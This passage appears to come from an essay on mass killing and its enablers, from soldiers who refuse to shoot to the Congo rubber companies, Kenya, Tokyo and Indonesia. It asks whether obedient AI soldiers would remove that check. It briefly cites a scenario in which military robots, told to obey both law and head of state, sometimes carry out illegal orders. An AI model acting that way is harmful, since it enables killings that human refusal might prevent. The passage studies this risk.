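The calculation fails when refusals spread, as they did in Milgram's experiment when other participants walked out. A commander may then lose most of the unit at once, and bringing a quarter more men does not help. Refusal therefore does little to protect a despised minority whose killers feel safe among their comrades. It does much more to protect a large crowd of citizens who resemble the soldiers' own families, though a ruler with obedient machines could fire on that crowd too.

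This protection matters even if refusals rarely stop a massacre directly. When security forces abandon a government, they may end its rule and prevent killings it would have carried out later, though nobody can count the deaths avoided. Rulers who expect their soldiers to refuse may also never give the order, and such cases leave little historical record.

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an internet forum, compares robot soldiers to the police of past empires, who were recruited from a different ethnic group than the people they controlled so that they would carry out brutal orders. One commenter objects that after shooting protesters, a government still needs taxes and work from people who hate it, and robots are no better than riflemen at persuading them. Another replies that a state whose wealth comes from mines and automated factories needs less from its people. The first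 commenter accepts that robots could hold the mines if the ruler were willing to kill or drive out the inhabitants. Dependence on the population's labour may therefore restrain rulers even when their soldiers do not, but AI that replaces workers would weaken that restraint too.

### Evasion, leaks and testimony

People also resist orders without openly refusing them. Browning describes policemen who let Jews slip away on patrol when no zealous comrade was watching, or who fired and deliberately missed. Some would not shoot infants where they found them and instead carried them to the assembly point, where someone else killed them. These evasions saved some people for a time, though nobody knows how many. A machine would not miss on purpose unless someone designed it to, and its owner could check every shot.

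Leaks can do more political damage. Within weeks of Xu's refusal, foreign news agencies were reporting it and leaflets in Tiananmen Square were calling him a hero of democracy. The prosecutor held this against him. In East Germany the Stasi tried to keep Western journalists from covering the protests, but West German television showed the Leipzig march, which encouraged protests elsewhere. An automated police force could not have stopped the cameras through obedience alone, because they belonged to outsiders. Xu's refusal, by contrast, became known because people inside the army talked.

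Much of what historians know about Battalion 101 comes from interrogations of its former members in the 1960s, too late to help the victims. If machines had done the shooting, there would have been far fewer participants to question.

The usual answer is that machines could be better than people on all these points. The law-following AI that O'Keefe and his colleagues propose would refuse illegal orders, and it would not share the fear of losing face that kept Trapp's men obedient. Engineers can also make it log every instruction. Barak thinks AI can extend oversight as much as surveillance. Every copy of a well-designed system might have refused at Józefów, where only a minority of the men did.

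The same uniformity is a weakness, because whoever can change the system's instructions changes every copy. Forethought describes a plausible scenario in which this goes wrong without anyone plotting it. An army buys robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

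A machine that refused only illegal orders might well have obeyed the order to enter Beijing that Xu refused. China's constitution allowed the government to impose martial law in parts of the city, and the government did so on 20 May. Xu suggested that the legislature discuss the matter, but his main objection was that soldiers could not tell protesters from bystanders. A machine that refused on such grounds would need the authority to overrule its commanders on a question of judgement, which few governments would grant.

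Logs raise a similar problem of control, because a government that orders a killing will usually hold the records of it. The Chinese army filmed Xu's entire trial, but the public didn't see the video until someone leaked it 35 years later.

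## The Congo rubber companies and business complicity in mass killing

The governments in Beijing and Leipzig relied on their own soldiers and police, but other rulers have left much of the violence to companies. The largest such case is the Congo Free State, a territory more than 75 times the size of Belgium, which the Belgian king Leopold II ruled from 1885 to 1908. Its rubber companies had armed guards, prisons and the right to collect taxes. Other firms have killed nobody themselves but have sold poison to killers or paid them for safe passage. Companies matter to the argument about AI because they build most advanced AI systems.

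### How the rubber system worked

European governments recognised Leopold's claim to the Congo basin at the time of the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. He was a constitutional king in Belgium, but no parliament limited his power in the Congo. The venture lost money until about 1890, when the inflatable tyre created a worldwide demand for rubber, which grew wild in the Congo's forests. In 1891 and 1892 Leopold claimed all "vacant" land for the state, including forests that people had long used. He kept 250,000 square kilometres under his personal rule and leased other large tracts, called concessions, to private companies.

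*Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes, 2010) attributes much of this to a lack of money. The state had few officials and little capital, so it treated forced labour as a tax, which people without currency could pay in rubber. It saved the cost of collecting that tax by leasing land to companies, in which it kept a large financial interest. It gave one of them, the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company (ABIR), the sole right to forest products in a northern river basin for 30 years and police powers there. The state also supplied guns, ammunition and soldiers to help ABIR set up trading posts, and from 1898 it owned half of the company's shares.

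Each post kept a list of the men in nearby villages, and each man at first owed four kilograms of dried rubber a fortnight. Gatherers soon used up the closest vines. An official in another concession estimated that meeting the quota took about 24 days of work a month. Each post had between 65 and 100 armed sentries living in the villages at the villagers' expense. They flogged, imprisoned or killed people to keep production up. Another 25 to 80 men with modern rifles stayed at the post to put down rebellions.

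When a man fell short of his rubber quota, the company took his family hostage and left him free to keep gathering rubber. Later its agents jailed the chiefs of villages that missed their quotas, and one post held 44 chiefs in July 1902. In 1899 two posts each recorded three to ten deaths a day among their prisoners.

The European agent who ran a post earned about 1,800 francs a year plus a 2 per cent commission on the rubber. In 1903 the agent at Bongandanga made 16,800 francs in commission. If production fell, the company took the lost profit out of the agent's pay. A sentry who failed to enforce the quota risked prison, a flogging or a fine of half his wages. In 1897 a kilogram of rubber cost ABIR 1.35 francs and sold in Europe for up to 10 francs.

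Under this system, Leopold demanded revenue, the company set quotas, and the men on the spot decided how much violence it took to meet them, so nobody had to order a massacre. Historians generally agree that the Free State never had a policy of extermination, which is why most of them do not call the killing genocide.

Some people resisted from inside. Stanislas Lefranc, a Belgian magistrate, protested against the public flogging of children, but his superiors ignored him. African soldiers in the Force Publique, Leopold's colonial army, mutinied in 1895 and fought on for years. Fear of mutiny lay behind the best-known atrocity, the severing of hands. White officers worried that soldiers would waste cartridges on hunting or save them for a revolt. They could not watch every shot, so they demanded a severed hand as proof that each bullet had killed a person. Some soldiers shot an animal and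 then cut a hand from a living person to make up the count.

Steamboats and breech-loading rifles also helped. Slave traders who had raided the area earlier took mainly ivory and captives because they had a long way to carry everything home. Steamboats made it profitable to strip the forest of rubber, which is bulky.

### How many people died

Estimates of the fall in the Congo's population between 1885 and 1908 run from 1.2 million to 10 million. Nobody counted the inhabitants at the start, and the first census, in 1924, found about 10 million people. Adam Hochschild's *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998) popularised the highest figure. It rests partly on the judgement of a Belgian commission in 1919 that about half the population had perished. The size of the loss then follows from a short calculation:

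loss = remaining population × share lost ÷ (1 − share lost)

If the population fell by half to 10 million, the loss was 10 million. Some researchers prefer an estimate of one fifth, which gives a loss of 2.5 million.

The evidence that the Congo lost half its population came from the rubber provinces, where conditions were worst. The historian Jan Vansina accepted that estimate but later abandoned it. He found that the Kuba people of the Congo grew in number until about 1900, then declined by a quarter by 1919, mainly through disease. He concluded that figures from the rubber provinces could not be applied to the whole country.

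The later counts also have problems. Sanderson (2022), in *Le Congo belge entre mythe et réalité*, found that fear of depopulation ran through Belgian colonial writing, so the officials who collected the data may have expected to find a decline. The historian Patrick Manning argues that Africa's population in the colonial period was much larger than researchers had thought, about 175 million in 1930 instead of 140 million. If the Congo's later population was also larger, the estimated loss rises for those who assume that half the people died, but falls for those who subtract the later population from an independent estimate for 1885.

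Because the records are poor, Sanderson has tried to estimate the population decline from the age and sex structure of later populations. Model life tables show what mix of ages a given death rate tends to produce, so a researcher can work back from that mix to the death rate. Sanderson puts the population in 1885 at 10 to 15 million. In 2020 he concluded that a fall of 1 to 5 million was demographically possible and that the lower end was the most reasonable.

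Some of the decline came from fewer births, and violence caused a minority of the deaths. Sleeping sickness may have killed 500,000 people in 1901 alone. Venereal disease left nearly half the women in parts of the centre and north-east without a living child. The rubber system made all this worse, since soldiers carried infections from district to district and men gathering rubber in the forest could not clear new fields. Vansina estimated that violence killed less than 5 per cent of the Kuba and their neighbours the Kete. Nobody knows whether that share held everywhere, but if it did, violence killed at most 500,000 to 750,000 of Sanderson's 10 to 15 million. Rummel would have counted the deaths of hostages and forced labourers as democide, and perhaps some of the epidemic deaths too.

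### Casement's report and the end of the Free State

Outsiders exposed the system. George Washington Williams, an American visitor, published an open letter to Leopold in 1890, and British and Swedish missionaries reported mutilations. E. D. Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber, and he went on to lead the British campaign against the system.

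In May 1903 the House of Commons passed a resolution condemning the Free State. Roger Casement, the British consul at Boma, the Free State's capital, then toured the interior and delivered his report in December. The government presented it to the Commons on 11 February 1904 (Hansard 1904). Alice Seeley Harris, a missionary's wife, photographed a father looking at the severed hand and foot of his five-year-old daughter, whom ABIR's sentries had killed.

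Leopold's officials had already replied to Britain in September 1903 that the state was working its own property, that Africans had no real title to forests they had never exploited, and that Britain's colonial wars had killed many Africans too. Leopold then appointed a commission of inquiry, presumably hoping it would clear him, but it confirmed the reports. The rubber was also running out, because villagers cut down vines to meet their quotas or in the hope that ABIR would leave. The state took back the company's concession in 1906.

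Belgium annexed the Congo on 15 November 1908. The reformers had wanted this, since most of them objected to Leopold's methods and not to colonial rule. Before the handover, his staff spent more than a week burning the Free State's archives.

Conditions improved considerably, though many of the same officials stayed on. The new administration partly suppressed forced labour, but it demanded some days of unpaid labour each year and imposed a money tax that pushed people into working for European employers. The Congo's government now answered to a parliament, which helped, although elected governments have also killed on a large scale in their colonies, as Britain later did in Kenya.

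### The Banda Islands, 1621

Nearly three centuries earlier, the Dutch East India Company had conquered the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia. The parliament of the Dutch Republic had chartered the company in 1602 and allowed it to make treaties, build forts and wage war in Asia. The company wanted a monopoly of nutmeg, which then came almost entirely from the Bandas. The islanders kept selling to its rivals, and in 1609 they killed a Dutch admiral who had come to negotiate.

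In 1621 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, governor-general of the Dutch East India Company, invaded the Banda Islands with Dutch soldiers and Japanese mercenaries. They executed dozens of local leaders, burned villages and deported survivors. Of the islands' about 15,000 people, some 14,000 died, were enslaved or fled. By one estimate, the massacre itself killed 2,500 to 2,800. The company then brought in enslaved workers to grow the nutmeg. A letter to Amsterdam took half a year or more to arrive, so neither the Dutch parliament nor the company's directors could have stopped Coen once he had sailed.

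### Whether such a company is a state

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published articles on state responsibility in 2001. They treat the acts of any body that a state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority as acts of that state, even when the body exceeds its instructions. The Free State gave ABIR police powers, and the Dutch parliament gave Coen's company the right to wage war. By this test, the deaths count as killings by states.

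The Congo deaths could arguably be counted as private killing, because shareholders received the profit and managers made the decisions. Whether they count as state or private killing makes some difference to the ratio between the two from 1900 to 1987. On the recount that includes famine, governments killed about 106 million people and private actors killed 21 to 28 million. The table adds the Congo's losses to either the state or the private total.

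| Congo deaths added | State deaths per private death, if the state is responsible | If the companies are responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 million | 3.8–5.1 | 3.6–4.8 |
| 10 million | 4.1–5.5 | 2.8–3.4 |

The table exaggerates the effect because it counts the whole fall in population as killing and includes losses from before 1900. It also attributes all the deaths to the companies, although the Force Publique itself collected rubber in large areas. Even so, governments killed more people than companies in every cell. The conquest of the Banda Islands falls outside the period and is too small to change the ratio.

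A libertarian such as Caplan could say that the Congo shows what happens when a government lends out its power, while a critic of business could blame the commissions and dividends. The state-run districts give the libertarian some support. Soldiers there enforced quotas with the same raids and hostages, and one of the most feared men in the Congo, Léon Fiévez, was a state official rather than a company agent. But the state ran those districts for profit too, so they do not rule out the profit motive as a cause. Ordinary merchants also wanted profit, but they had no police powers and had to buy their rubber.

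### Firms that supplied the killers

Zyklon B was a cyanide pesticide for killing lice and other vermin. At Auschwitz the SS used it to murder about a million people, nearly all of them Jews. Much of the gas came from Tesch & Stabenow, a Hamburg firm that supplied the SS and the army. In March 1946 a British military court tried its owner, Bruno Tesch, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and a technician, Joachim Drosihn. The prosecution had to prove that

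- the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B,
- the firm had supplied the gas, and
- the accused knew what the SS was using it for.

The defendants said they had sold Zyklon B only as a pesticide. A former bookkeeper testified that he had seen a travel report in which Tesch described advising the army to kill Jews with gas instead of shooting them. The court sentenced Tesch and Weinbacher to death and acquitted Drosihn. The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, had said that knowledge alone could not make Drosihn guilty if he had no power to influence or prevent the sales.

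I.G. Farben, Germany's largest chemical company, owned a large share of Degesch, the firm that controlled the production and sale of Zyklon B. It also used prisoners to build a synthetic rubber and fuel plant at Auschwitz. At least 10,000 of them died there, and some estimates exceed 25,000. An American tribunal at Nuremberg tried 23 of the company's directors and managers in 1947–48. It convicted 13 of plundering companies in occupied countries or using slave labour, and sentenced them to between eighteen months and eight years in prison. Three defendants had sat on the supervisory board of Degesch, but the judges found too little evidence that they knew about the gassing.

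On slave labour, the tribunal largely accepted that the Nazi government had forced companies to take the workers it assigned. It convicted only five men on that charge, all of whom had sought prisoners on their own initiative. One judge, Paul Hebert, dissented because he thought the whole board shared responsibility. All the convicted men were free by the early 1950s.

### Lafarge in Syria

The French cement company Lafarge bought a plant at Jalabiya in northern Syria in 2008 and began production there in 2010, the year before the civil war. The Whistler's *Lafarge Convicted Of Financing ISIS, Other Terror Groups* (2026) reports that many other multinationals left as the fighting spread. Lafarge evacuated its foreign staff but kept its Syrian employees at work. In 2013 and 2014 it paid about 5.59 million euros to Islamic State, the al-Qaeda-linked Nusra Front and another Islamist group, Ahrar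 al-Sham. In return it got raw materials from quarries the groups controlled and safe passage for workers and lorries. Islamic State seized the plant in September 2014.

Eleven former Syrian employees of Lafarge and two campaigning organisations filed a criminal complaint against the company in 2016. Lafarge pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 to conspiring to support terrorist groups and paid 778 million dollars. In Paris, the defendants said they had not known about the groups' terrorist activities, according to Justice Rapid Response's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Terrorism in Syria*.

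The Paris criminal court rejected this on 13 April 2026. It convicted Lafarge and eight individuals, according to *An unprecedented verdict* by Kiefer and Lavite (2026), who write for the two organisations behind the complaint. The judges found that Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, "approved the principle of doing business with terrorist entities" (*Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge*, 2026), and sentenced him to six years in prison. They fined the company 1.125 million euros, the legal maximum and about a fifth of what it had paid the armed groups. Lafarge and its former executives also owe a customs fine of 4.57 million euros for breaching sanctions, according to blue News' *Lafarge appeals against terrorism financing verdict* (2026).

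Lafarge and the eight others convicted have all appealed. El Baghouani (2026), in *France : Lafarge et les huit autres condamnés font appel de leurs peines*, reported on 28 April that the appeal would reopen the whole case and that the court had not set a date. She puts Islamic State's share of the money at just over 500,000 euros.

Lafarge was convicted of financing terrorism, which under French law covers anyone who provides money knowing it is meant for terrorist acts, whether or not an attack follows. The conviction therefore does not establish that Lafarge was complicit in Islamic State's killings. A separate investigation into complicity in crimes against humanity was still open when the court gave its verdict.

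### The legal test for complicity

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia stated the usual international test in its *Furundžija* judgment of 1998. A person aids and abets a crime by

1. giving practical assistance, encouragement or moral support that has a substantial effect on the crime, and
2. knowing that this assists the crime.

An accomplice need not want the victims dead. Tesch's case fits the test well, because the gas he supplied was the murder weapon and the court found that he knew it was being used to kill people. France's highest criminal court ruled similarly in 2021 that Lafarge could face a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity even if it had not shared Islamic State's aims.

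The International Criminal Court's statute sets a stricter rule, requiring that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A supplier who knows about the killing but cares only about the sale might escape conviction, unless judges infer the purpose from the knowledge. The court also can try only people, not companies.

American courts have been reluctant to hold suppliers of general services liable. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism law. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew Islamic State used their platforms, but they had given it no special treatment and had no particular connection to the attack.

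### What this record implies for AI companies

In 1903 ABIR had 58 European agents running 49 posts in a concession about the size of Austria. With 65 to 100 village sentries at each post, the agents depended on some 3,200 to 4,900 armed men, who could steal, lie about their cartridges or rebel. A company with obedient AI would have less to fear from its own guards. Keeping such systems away from governments would therefore not be enough to prevent mass killing if a company gained police powers.

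No AI developer has anything like those powers to tax villages or jail chiefs. A developer's influence over killing would mostly be that of a supplier to a state, like Tesch or I.G. Farben. The record of suppliers is discouraging, but it is biased because courts examine the firms that went along and rarely those that turned down contracts. The multinationals that left Syria show that refusal was possible, at least when staying was dangerous and the market was small.

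An AI company may also have more control than Tesch, who could not take back the gas once he had delivered it. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can see how a customer uses it and cut the customer off, which also makes it harder for the developer to claim ignorance. The company loses that advantage if it publishes the model for anyone to download, or installs it on a government's closed network where it cannot see the requests. In that case, contract terms may be the only limit left, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over terms of this kind.

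The test of knowledge is also harder to apply to AI than to poison. A pesticide firm that sells a camp far more gas than it needs to kill lice has reason to ask why. A ministry that uses a language model to sort names might be planning vaccinations or arrests, and the company may see only the list. Morel worked out what was happening in the Congo from the cargo of ships in a public port. Outsiders would find it much harder to infer abuses like these from a government's use of software.

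## Kenya, Tokyo and Indonesia: mass killing by democracies

Conditions in the Congo improved once its rulers had to answer to Belgium's parliament, which fits Rummel's view that elected governments rarely kill on a large scale. But elected governments have also carried out or assisted some very large killings. British forces killed many thousands of people while suppressing a rebellion in Kenya in the 1950s. American bombers burned down about a quarter of Tokyo in one night in 1945. In 1965–66 American officials secretly helped the Indonesian army while it was killing hundreds of thousands of civilians. Hardly any of the victims in these three cases could vote in British or American elections.

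### The Kenya Emergency, 1952–60

The Mau Mau rebellion drew most of its members from the Kikuyu, a people of about 1.5 million who had lost much of their land to white settlers. Members swore a secret oath, and the movement killed people who refused or broke it. The rebels killed about 1,800 African civilians and 32 settlers.

The British cabinet authorised a state of emergency on 14 October 1952, and Kenya's governor, Sir Evelyn Baring, declared it six days later. The High Court judgment in *Mutua & Ors v The Foreign & Commonwealth Office* (McCombe, 2011) describes how two ministers in London gave General George Erskine full command of all the colony's security forces, including the police, in June 1953. Baring's emergency regulations allowed officials to detain suspects without trial, and the first camps opened in spring 1953.

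In 2005 the historians David Anderson and Caroline Elkins published detailed studies of the repression, *Histories of the Hanged* and *Britain's Gulag*. The official number of detainees was 80,000, but Anderson puts it at up to 150,000 and Elkins thinks it may have reached 320,000. According to a review of both books in the London Review of Books, the authorities forced most of the remaining Kikuyu into "emergency villages" enclosed in barbed wire.

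The authorities hanged 1,090 people, more than the French executed in Algeria. Times Higher Education's *Truly inglorious end to Britain's 'dark, gritty and nasty' days of Empire* notes that two-thirds of the hangings took place while Britain was debating whether to abolish the death penalty at home. Anderson read the trial transcripts and found that many convictions depended on doubtful informers or on confessions that interrogators had beaten out of suspects. The emergency laws also extended the death penalty to offences far less serious than murder. The authorities reprieved about a third of those convicted of killing Africans, but nobody convicted of killing a settler.

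The men who carried out the violence included British soldiers, settlers in the Kenya Regiment, the police, and the Home Guard, a militia of Kikuyu loyal to the government. They had little reason to fear punishment. In 1962 a European officer described shooting three prisoners in a police station because they would not talk. He told a superior that they had tried to escape. The superior did not believe him, but ordered him only to bury the bodies and clean the wall.

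The colony's attorney-general, Eric Griffith-Jones, also approved violence in the camps. In June 1957 he wrote a memorandum on how guards could use force against detainees who resisted. The Conversation's *It makes a good story* quotes the memorandum as allowing guards to put a foot on a man's throat, stuff mud in his mouth and, as a last resort, knock him unconscious.

Some officials refused to accept the abuses. Colonel Arthur Young, whom London had sent to run Kenya's police, resigned after less than a year because Baring would not act against abuses by the security forces. Eileen Fletcher, a Quaker who had worked in the camps, left and published what she had seen. Barbara Castle and other Labour members of Parliament used such testimony to question ministers. The colonial secretary, Alan Lennox-Boyd, first denied the abuses, then blamed them on a few individuals and attacked the credibility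 of the witnesses.

### Hola and the limits of Parliament

In March 1959 guards at Hola camp beat 11 detainees to death and seriously injured about 60. The authorities at first said the men had died after drinking water. According to The Spectator (1959), ministers already had details of beatings in the camps but had relied on assurances from the officials who were allowing the beatings. A week before the deaths, a junior minister told the House of Commons about the safeguards against abuse.

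Hansard's *Hola Detention Camp* records the Labour opposition's motion regretting the lack of a public inquiry, which the government used its majority to defeat. The next debate began at 10.22 p.m. on 27 July. Enoch Powell, a Conservative from the governing party, gave the best-known speech. New Statesman's *Enoch Powell, 1959* (2010) quotes his argument that the dead men's character could not excuse anyone from the consequences of killing them.

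Hola embarrassed the government enough to change its policy. The British had largely defeated Mau Mau by 1956, but the camps stayed open. A new colonial secretary, Iain Macleod, released most of the remaining detainees, and the emergency ended in January 1960.

The Conservatives nevertheless won the general election of October 1959 with a larger majority. Kenyans were subjects of the British crown but could not vote in British elections, and few British voters took much interest in the colonies. Distance also weakened the government's control over its officials, which ministers could use as an excuse. Terence Gavaghan, a district officer, said that the gap between policy-makers and "local functionaries in a small remote place" was too wide for proper control.

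### How many people died in Kenya

| Estimate | Deaths | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Official count | 11,503 | Mau Mau recorded as killed in combat |
| Anderson | More than 20,000 | Mau Mau killed, including unrecorded deaths |
| Blacker | 30,000–60,000 | All deaths above the normal rate, including from disease and hunger |
| Elkins | 130,000–300,000 | Kikuyu "unaccounted for" in the 1962 census |

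Elkins compared Kenya's censuses of 1948 and 1962. She assumed that the Kikuyu population should have grown as fast as other African groups in Kenya and treated the shortfall as people missing. In short,

missing people = population in 1948 × (1 + expected growth rate)^14 − population in 1962

The estimate of missing people is very sensitive to the assumed growth rate. For example, a population of 1 million reaches 1.51 million after 14 years if it grows by 3 per cent a year, and 1.62 million if it grows by 3.5 per cent, so half a percentage point changes the estimate by more than 100,000 people. The estimate also includes children who were never born, and the boundaries of ethnic categories changed between the two censuses.

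John Blacker, a demographer who had planned the analysis of Kenya's 1962 census, estimated the number of extra deaths during the emergency in *The demography of Mau Mau* (2007). Women had told census officials how many children they had borne and how many had survived, and he used their answers to calculate how far death rates had risen. He thought that 50,000 extra deaths was "as good a guess as any", and that just over half of the dead were children under ten. He also found that the Kikuyu normally had lower death rates than the groups to which Elkins compared them, so the comparison could not measure the effect of the emergency.

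Blacker's estimate of total deaths is the most convincing of the four, although he admitted that his data were fragile. It includes about 15,000 violent deaths that the authorities had already acknowledged. Most of the other victims probably died from hunger and disease after the British moved them into crowded villages, or from violence that nobody recorded. As with the Chinese and Soviet famines, the total depends heavily on whether deaths from hunger and disease count as killing.

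### The hidden files

Before Kenya became independent in 1963, British officials burned many papers and sent about 1,500 files to Britain. *The Migrated Archives* (2011) gives the findings of Anthony Cary, a retired diplomat who investigated what had happened to the files. In 1961 the Colonial Office had told officials by telegram not to give new governments papers that might embarrass Britain. Kenya asked for the files back in 1967, 1974 and the early 1980s. Britain refused, partly because returning some files would draw attention to the others.

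Cary also found much ordinary confusion. Officials disagreed over who owned the files, and some came to believe the files held only routine papers. In 2007 the National Archives told the Foreign Office it was free to destroy them. A Foreign Office staff member objected because she knew they contained information that existed nowhere else.

In 2009, elderly Kenyans who said they had been tortured in the camps sued the British government. The government replied that the colonial administration had been a separate body and that a fair trial was impossible after so many years. In 2011 the Foreign Office admitted that it had the colonial administration's files, after historians advising the claimants found proof in Kenya's archives that the files had gone to London. Banton, a former National Archives specialist, puts the whole collection at just under 20,000 files, from Kenya and 37 other territories.

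The files have not resolved the dispute over the death toll, and historians already had much of the evidence of abuse. A copy of Griffith-Jones's memorandum, for instance, had been open to the public since the 1980s. The files mattered in court mainly because they made it hard for the government to complain about missing evidence, since it had been storing some of that evidence.

The British government settled in June 2013, when most of the people who had run the camps were dead. In *Statement to Parliament on settlement of Mau Mau claims*, Hague, the foreign secretary, expressed regret for the torture but continued to deny that British taxpayers were liable. According to The Independent, the 5,228 claimants shared £13.9 million, or £2,658 each, and their lawyers received £6 million.

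### The firebombing of Tokyo, March 1945

In September 1939 President Roosevelt appealed to the warring countries not to bomb civilians. The United States Army Air Forces entered the Second World War committed to precision bombing, meaning daylight attacks on particular factories and railways. Over Japan, the new B-29 bombers flew very high, where strong winds and cloud made accurate bombing almost impossible. Repeated raids on an aircraft engine plant outside Tokyo did little damage.

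American planners had been studying a different method, firebombing, since 1943. At a test site in Utah, they built copies of Japanese workers' houses, with straw mats inside, and dropped incendiary bombs on them to see which kinds worked best. They argued that much of Japan's war production took place in small workshops scattered among these houses, so burning a whole district would destroy the workshops and kill or drive out the workers.

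General Haywood Hansell, who commanded the bombers, preferred to keep attacking factories. General Henry Arnold, the head of the air forces, replaced him with General Curtis LeMay in January 1945. Washington wanted more fire raids, but LeMay himself chose to send the planes in low, at night and with most of their guns removed, so that they could carry more bombs.

On the night of 9 March, 279 bombers dropped about 1,665 tons of incendiaries, most of them filled with napalm, on one of the most crowded parts of Tokyo. The Americans lost 14 planes. Strong winds spread the fires over 16 square miles. Tokyo's police counted about 84,000 dead, and most later estimates are around 100,000. The fires left about a million people homeless.

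At that toll, each plane killed about 350 people on average, and its crew never saw them. At Józefów, each policeman had to face his victims, and some could not go on. American airmen later remembered smelling burning bodies in their planes, but they did not refuse in comparable numbers.

American newspapers reported the raid on their front pages, and *Time* magazine called it "a dream come true". Official statements emphasised the factories and workshops, but readers could see that most of the burned area was housing. Many had little sympathy for the people who lived there. In a Gallup poll in December 1944, 13 per cent of Americans wanted to kill all the Japanese after the war.

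Some senior officials were uneasy about the raids. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told President Truman in June that he did not want the United States to get a reputation for outdoing Hitler in atrocities. The raids continued, and by the time Japan surrendered in August, American bombers had burned large parts of more than 60 other cities and dropped two atomic bombs.

Voters could have objected to the bombing but mostly did not, because they wanted a quick victory with few American deaths. Elections make a government responsive to its own soldiers' families, which can make it more willing to kill foreign civilians.

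### American support for the Indonesian army, 1965–66

In 1965 Indonesia had the largest communist party outside the Soviet Union and China, with about 3 million members. On 1 October a group of junior officers kidnapped and killed six generals. Major General Suharto defeated them within days, blamed the communists and began to destroy the party. Over the next six months soldiers and civilian militias killed party members, trade unionists, peasants and many others whom neighbours had denounced.

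Most historians put the death toll at about 500,000. Estimates run from 78,500, an early official figure, to more than a million. The killers used knives and machetes as well as guns, and the army supplied lorries and lists of names. *The Army and the Indonesian Genocide* (2018), by the historian Jess Melvin, uses army records from the province of Aceh to show that commanders ordered and coordinated the campaign. Local commanders had some freedom in how they carried it out. In West Java, where the commander preferred mass arrests, far fewer people died. The killing wound down when the party no longer existed, and Suharto ruled until 1998.

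For years, the United States had wanted the Indonesian army to move against the communists. Its actions after the killing began became clearer only when it released its records. In a December 1965 cable, which the State Department published in 2001, Ambassador Marshall Green approved a payment of 50 million rupiah to a civilian group that the army had set up to fight the communists. He thought the risk of discovery was "as minimal as any black bag operation can be". American officials also arranged to supply the army with communications equipment.

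The embassy also gave the army the names of communist officials. In 1990 a former diplomat, Robert Martens, told the journalist Kathy Kadane that he had passed on lists of them, which she reported contained up to 5,000 names. He said he had compiled the lists from the communist press. Green wrote in 1966 that Indonesian security officials were apparently using the lists and seemed to lack even basic information about the party's leaders.

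In 2017 the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, published a selection from about 30,000 pages of embassy files. The files show that diplomats followed the massacres closely. In December 1965 one diplomat reported an estimate of 100,000 dead and described the political change as a "fantastic switch".

These records support a charge of complicity, but not the claim that Washington organised the killing. The diplomats plainly knew about the crime, as the *Furundžija* test requires, but it is harder to show that their help had a substantial effect on it. Even if the army killed everyone on the lists, they would account for about 1 per cent of the dead, and the massacres began before most of the American aid arrived. But the party's leaders mattered to the army out of proportion to their numbers, and encouragement from a superpower may have had more effect than the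 radios.

Historians disagree about the American role in the Indonesian killings. H. W. Brands argued in 1989 that the United States had little influence over events there. Bradley Simpson's *Economists with Guns* (2008) presents American officials as willing participants who encouraged the army and worried mainly that it might stop too soon. In 2016 a citizens' tribunal in The Hague, which had no legal authority, found the United States, Britain and Australia complicit.

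American newspapers reported the massacres, often as good news in the struggle against communism. The US government kept its aid secret, so voters who disapproved of the killing had no way of knowing that their government was involved. Robert Kennedy, then a senator, was one of the few politicians who publicly condemned the slaughter.

### Rummel's explanation of democratic restraint

Rummel attributes about 2 million of the 203 million deaths from war and democide between 1900 and 1987, or about 1 per cent, to democide by democracies. Almost all of the victims were foreigners. His count includes British and American bombing, the British concentration camps in South Africa and French killings in Algeria. He says that about 90 per cent of the citizens killed by their own democracies died in Spain, India and Peru, which he describes as only marginally democratic.

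The shortage of democracies explains only part of their low share of the deaths. Rummel estimated that they had about a quarter of the world's people in 1993, and they had a smaller share earlier in the century. If they had averaged only a tenth and killed at the same rate as other governments, they would have accounted for about 17 million of his 169 million democide deaths, more than eight times the number he found.

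His later total of 262 million weakens the comparison a little, because most of the roughly 55 million deaths he added outside China occurred under colonial rule. Many of these were under rulers such as Leopold, but Britain and France had elected parliaments and large empires. If democracies were responsible for a tenth of the 55 million, their toll would rise from 2 million to about 7.5 million, which is still under 3 per cent of the new total.

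Rummel's main explanation is that a free society puts its leaders under competing pressures, which he calls cross-pressures. He also cites democratic culture, in which people get used to bargaining and accept defeat because they expect another chance to win.

He attributes the killing of foreigners to secrecy, writing that in each case officials hid what they were doing "behind a conscious cover of lies and deceit". This explanation fits the payments in Indonesia. It fits Kenya only in part, because Castle and the newspapers had published much of the evidence years before Hola. It does not fit Tokyo, where the public knew what the bombers had done and mostly approved.

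Cross-pressures explain these cases better if the protection they give depends on who belongs to the society. The Kikuyu had no representatives in the House of Commons, and no American union or party represented the people of Tokyo or Indonesian peasants. Rummel's mechanism protects people who can organise and vote in the democracy, while everyone else has to rely on those people's sympathy.

### Sri Lanka and the evidence from wars

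Harff's counterexample of Sri Lanka in 1989–90 shows that even voters are not always safe from mass killing. Pro-government death squads were hunting the People's Liberation Front (JVP), a Marxist party in its second armed uprising. Most of the 13,000 to 30,000 dead were Sinhalese, the country's majority, and had the same right to vote as the people who ordered the killing. Emergency regulations let the security forces dispose of bodies without an inquest.

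Harff still found that genocide or politicide was three and a half times as likely under an autocracy as under a democracy when a state collapsed into crisis and the other risk factors were present. Butcher and colleagues' regressions gave a similar result. The risk in democracies is lower but not zero, and Sri Lanka shows that an armed uprising can remove much of the protection.

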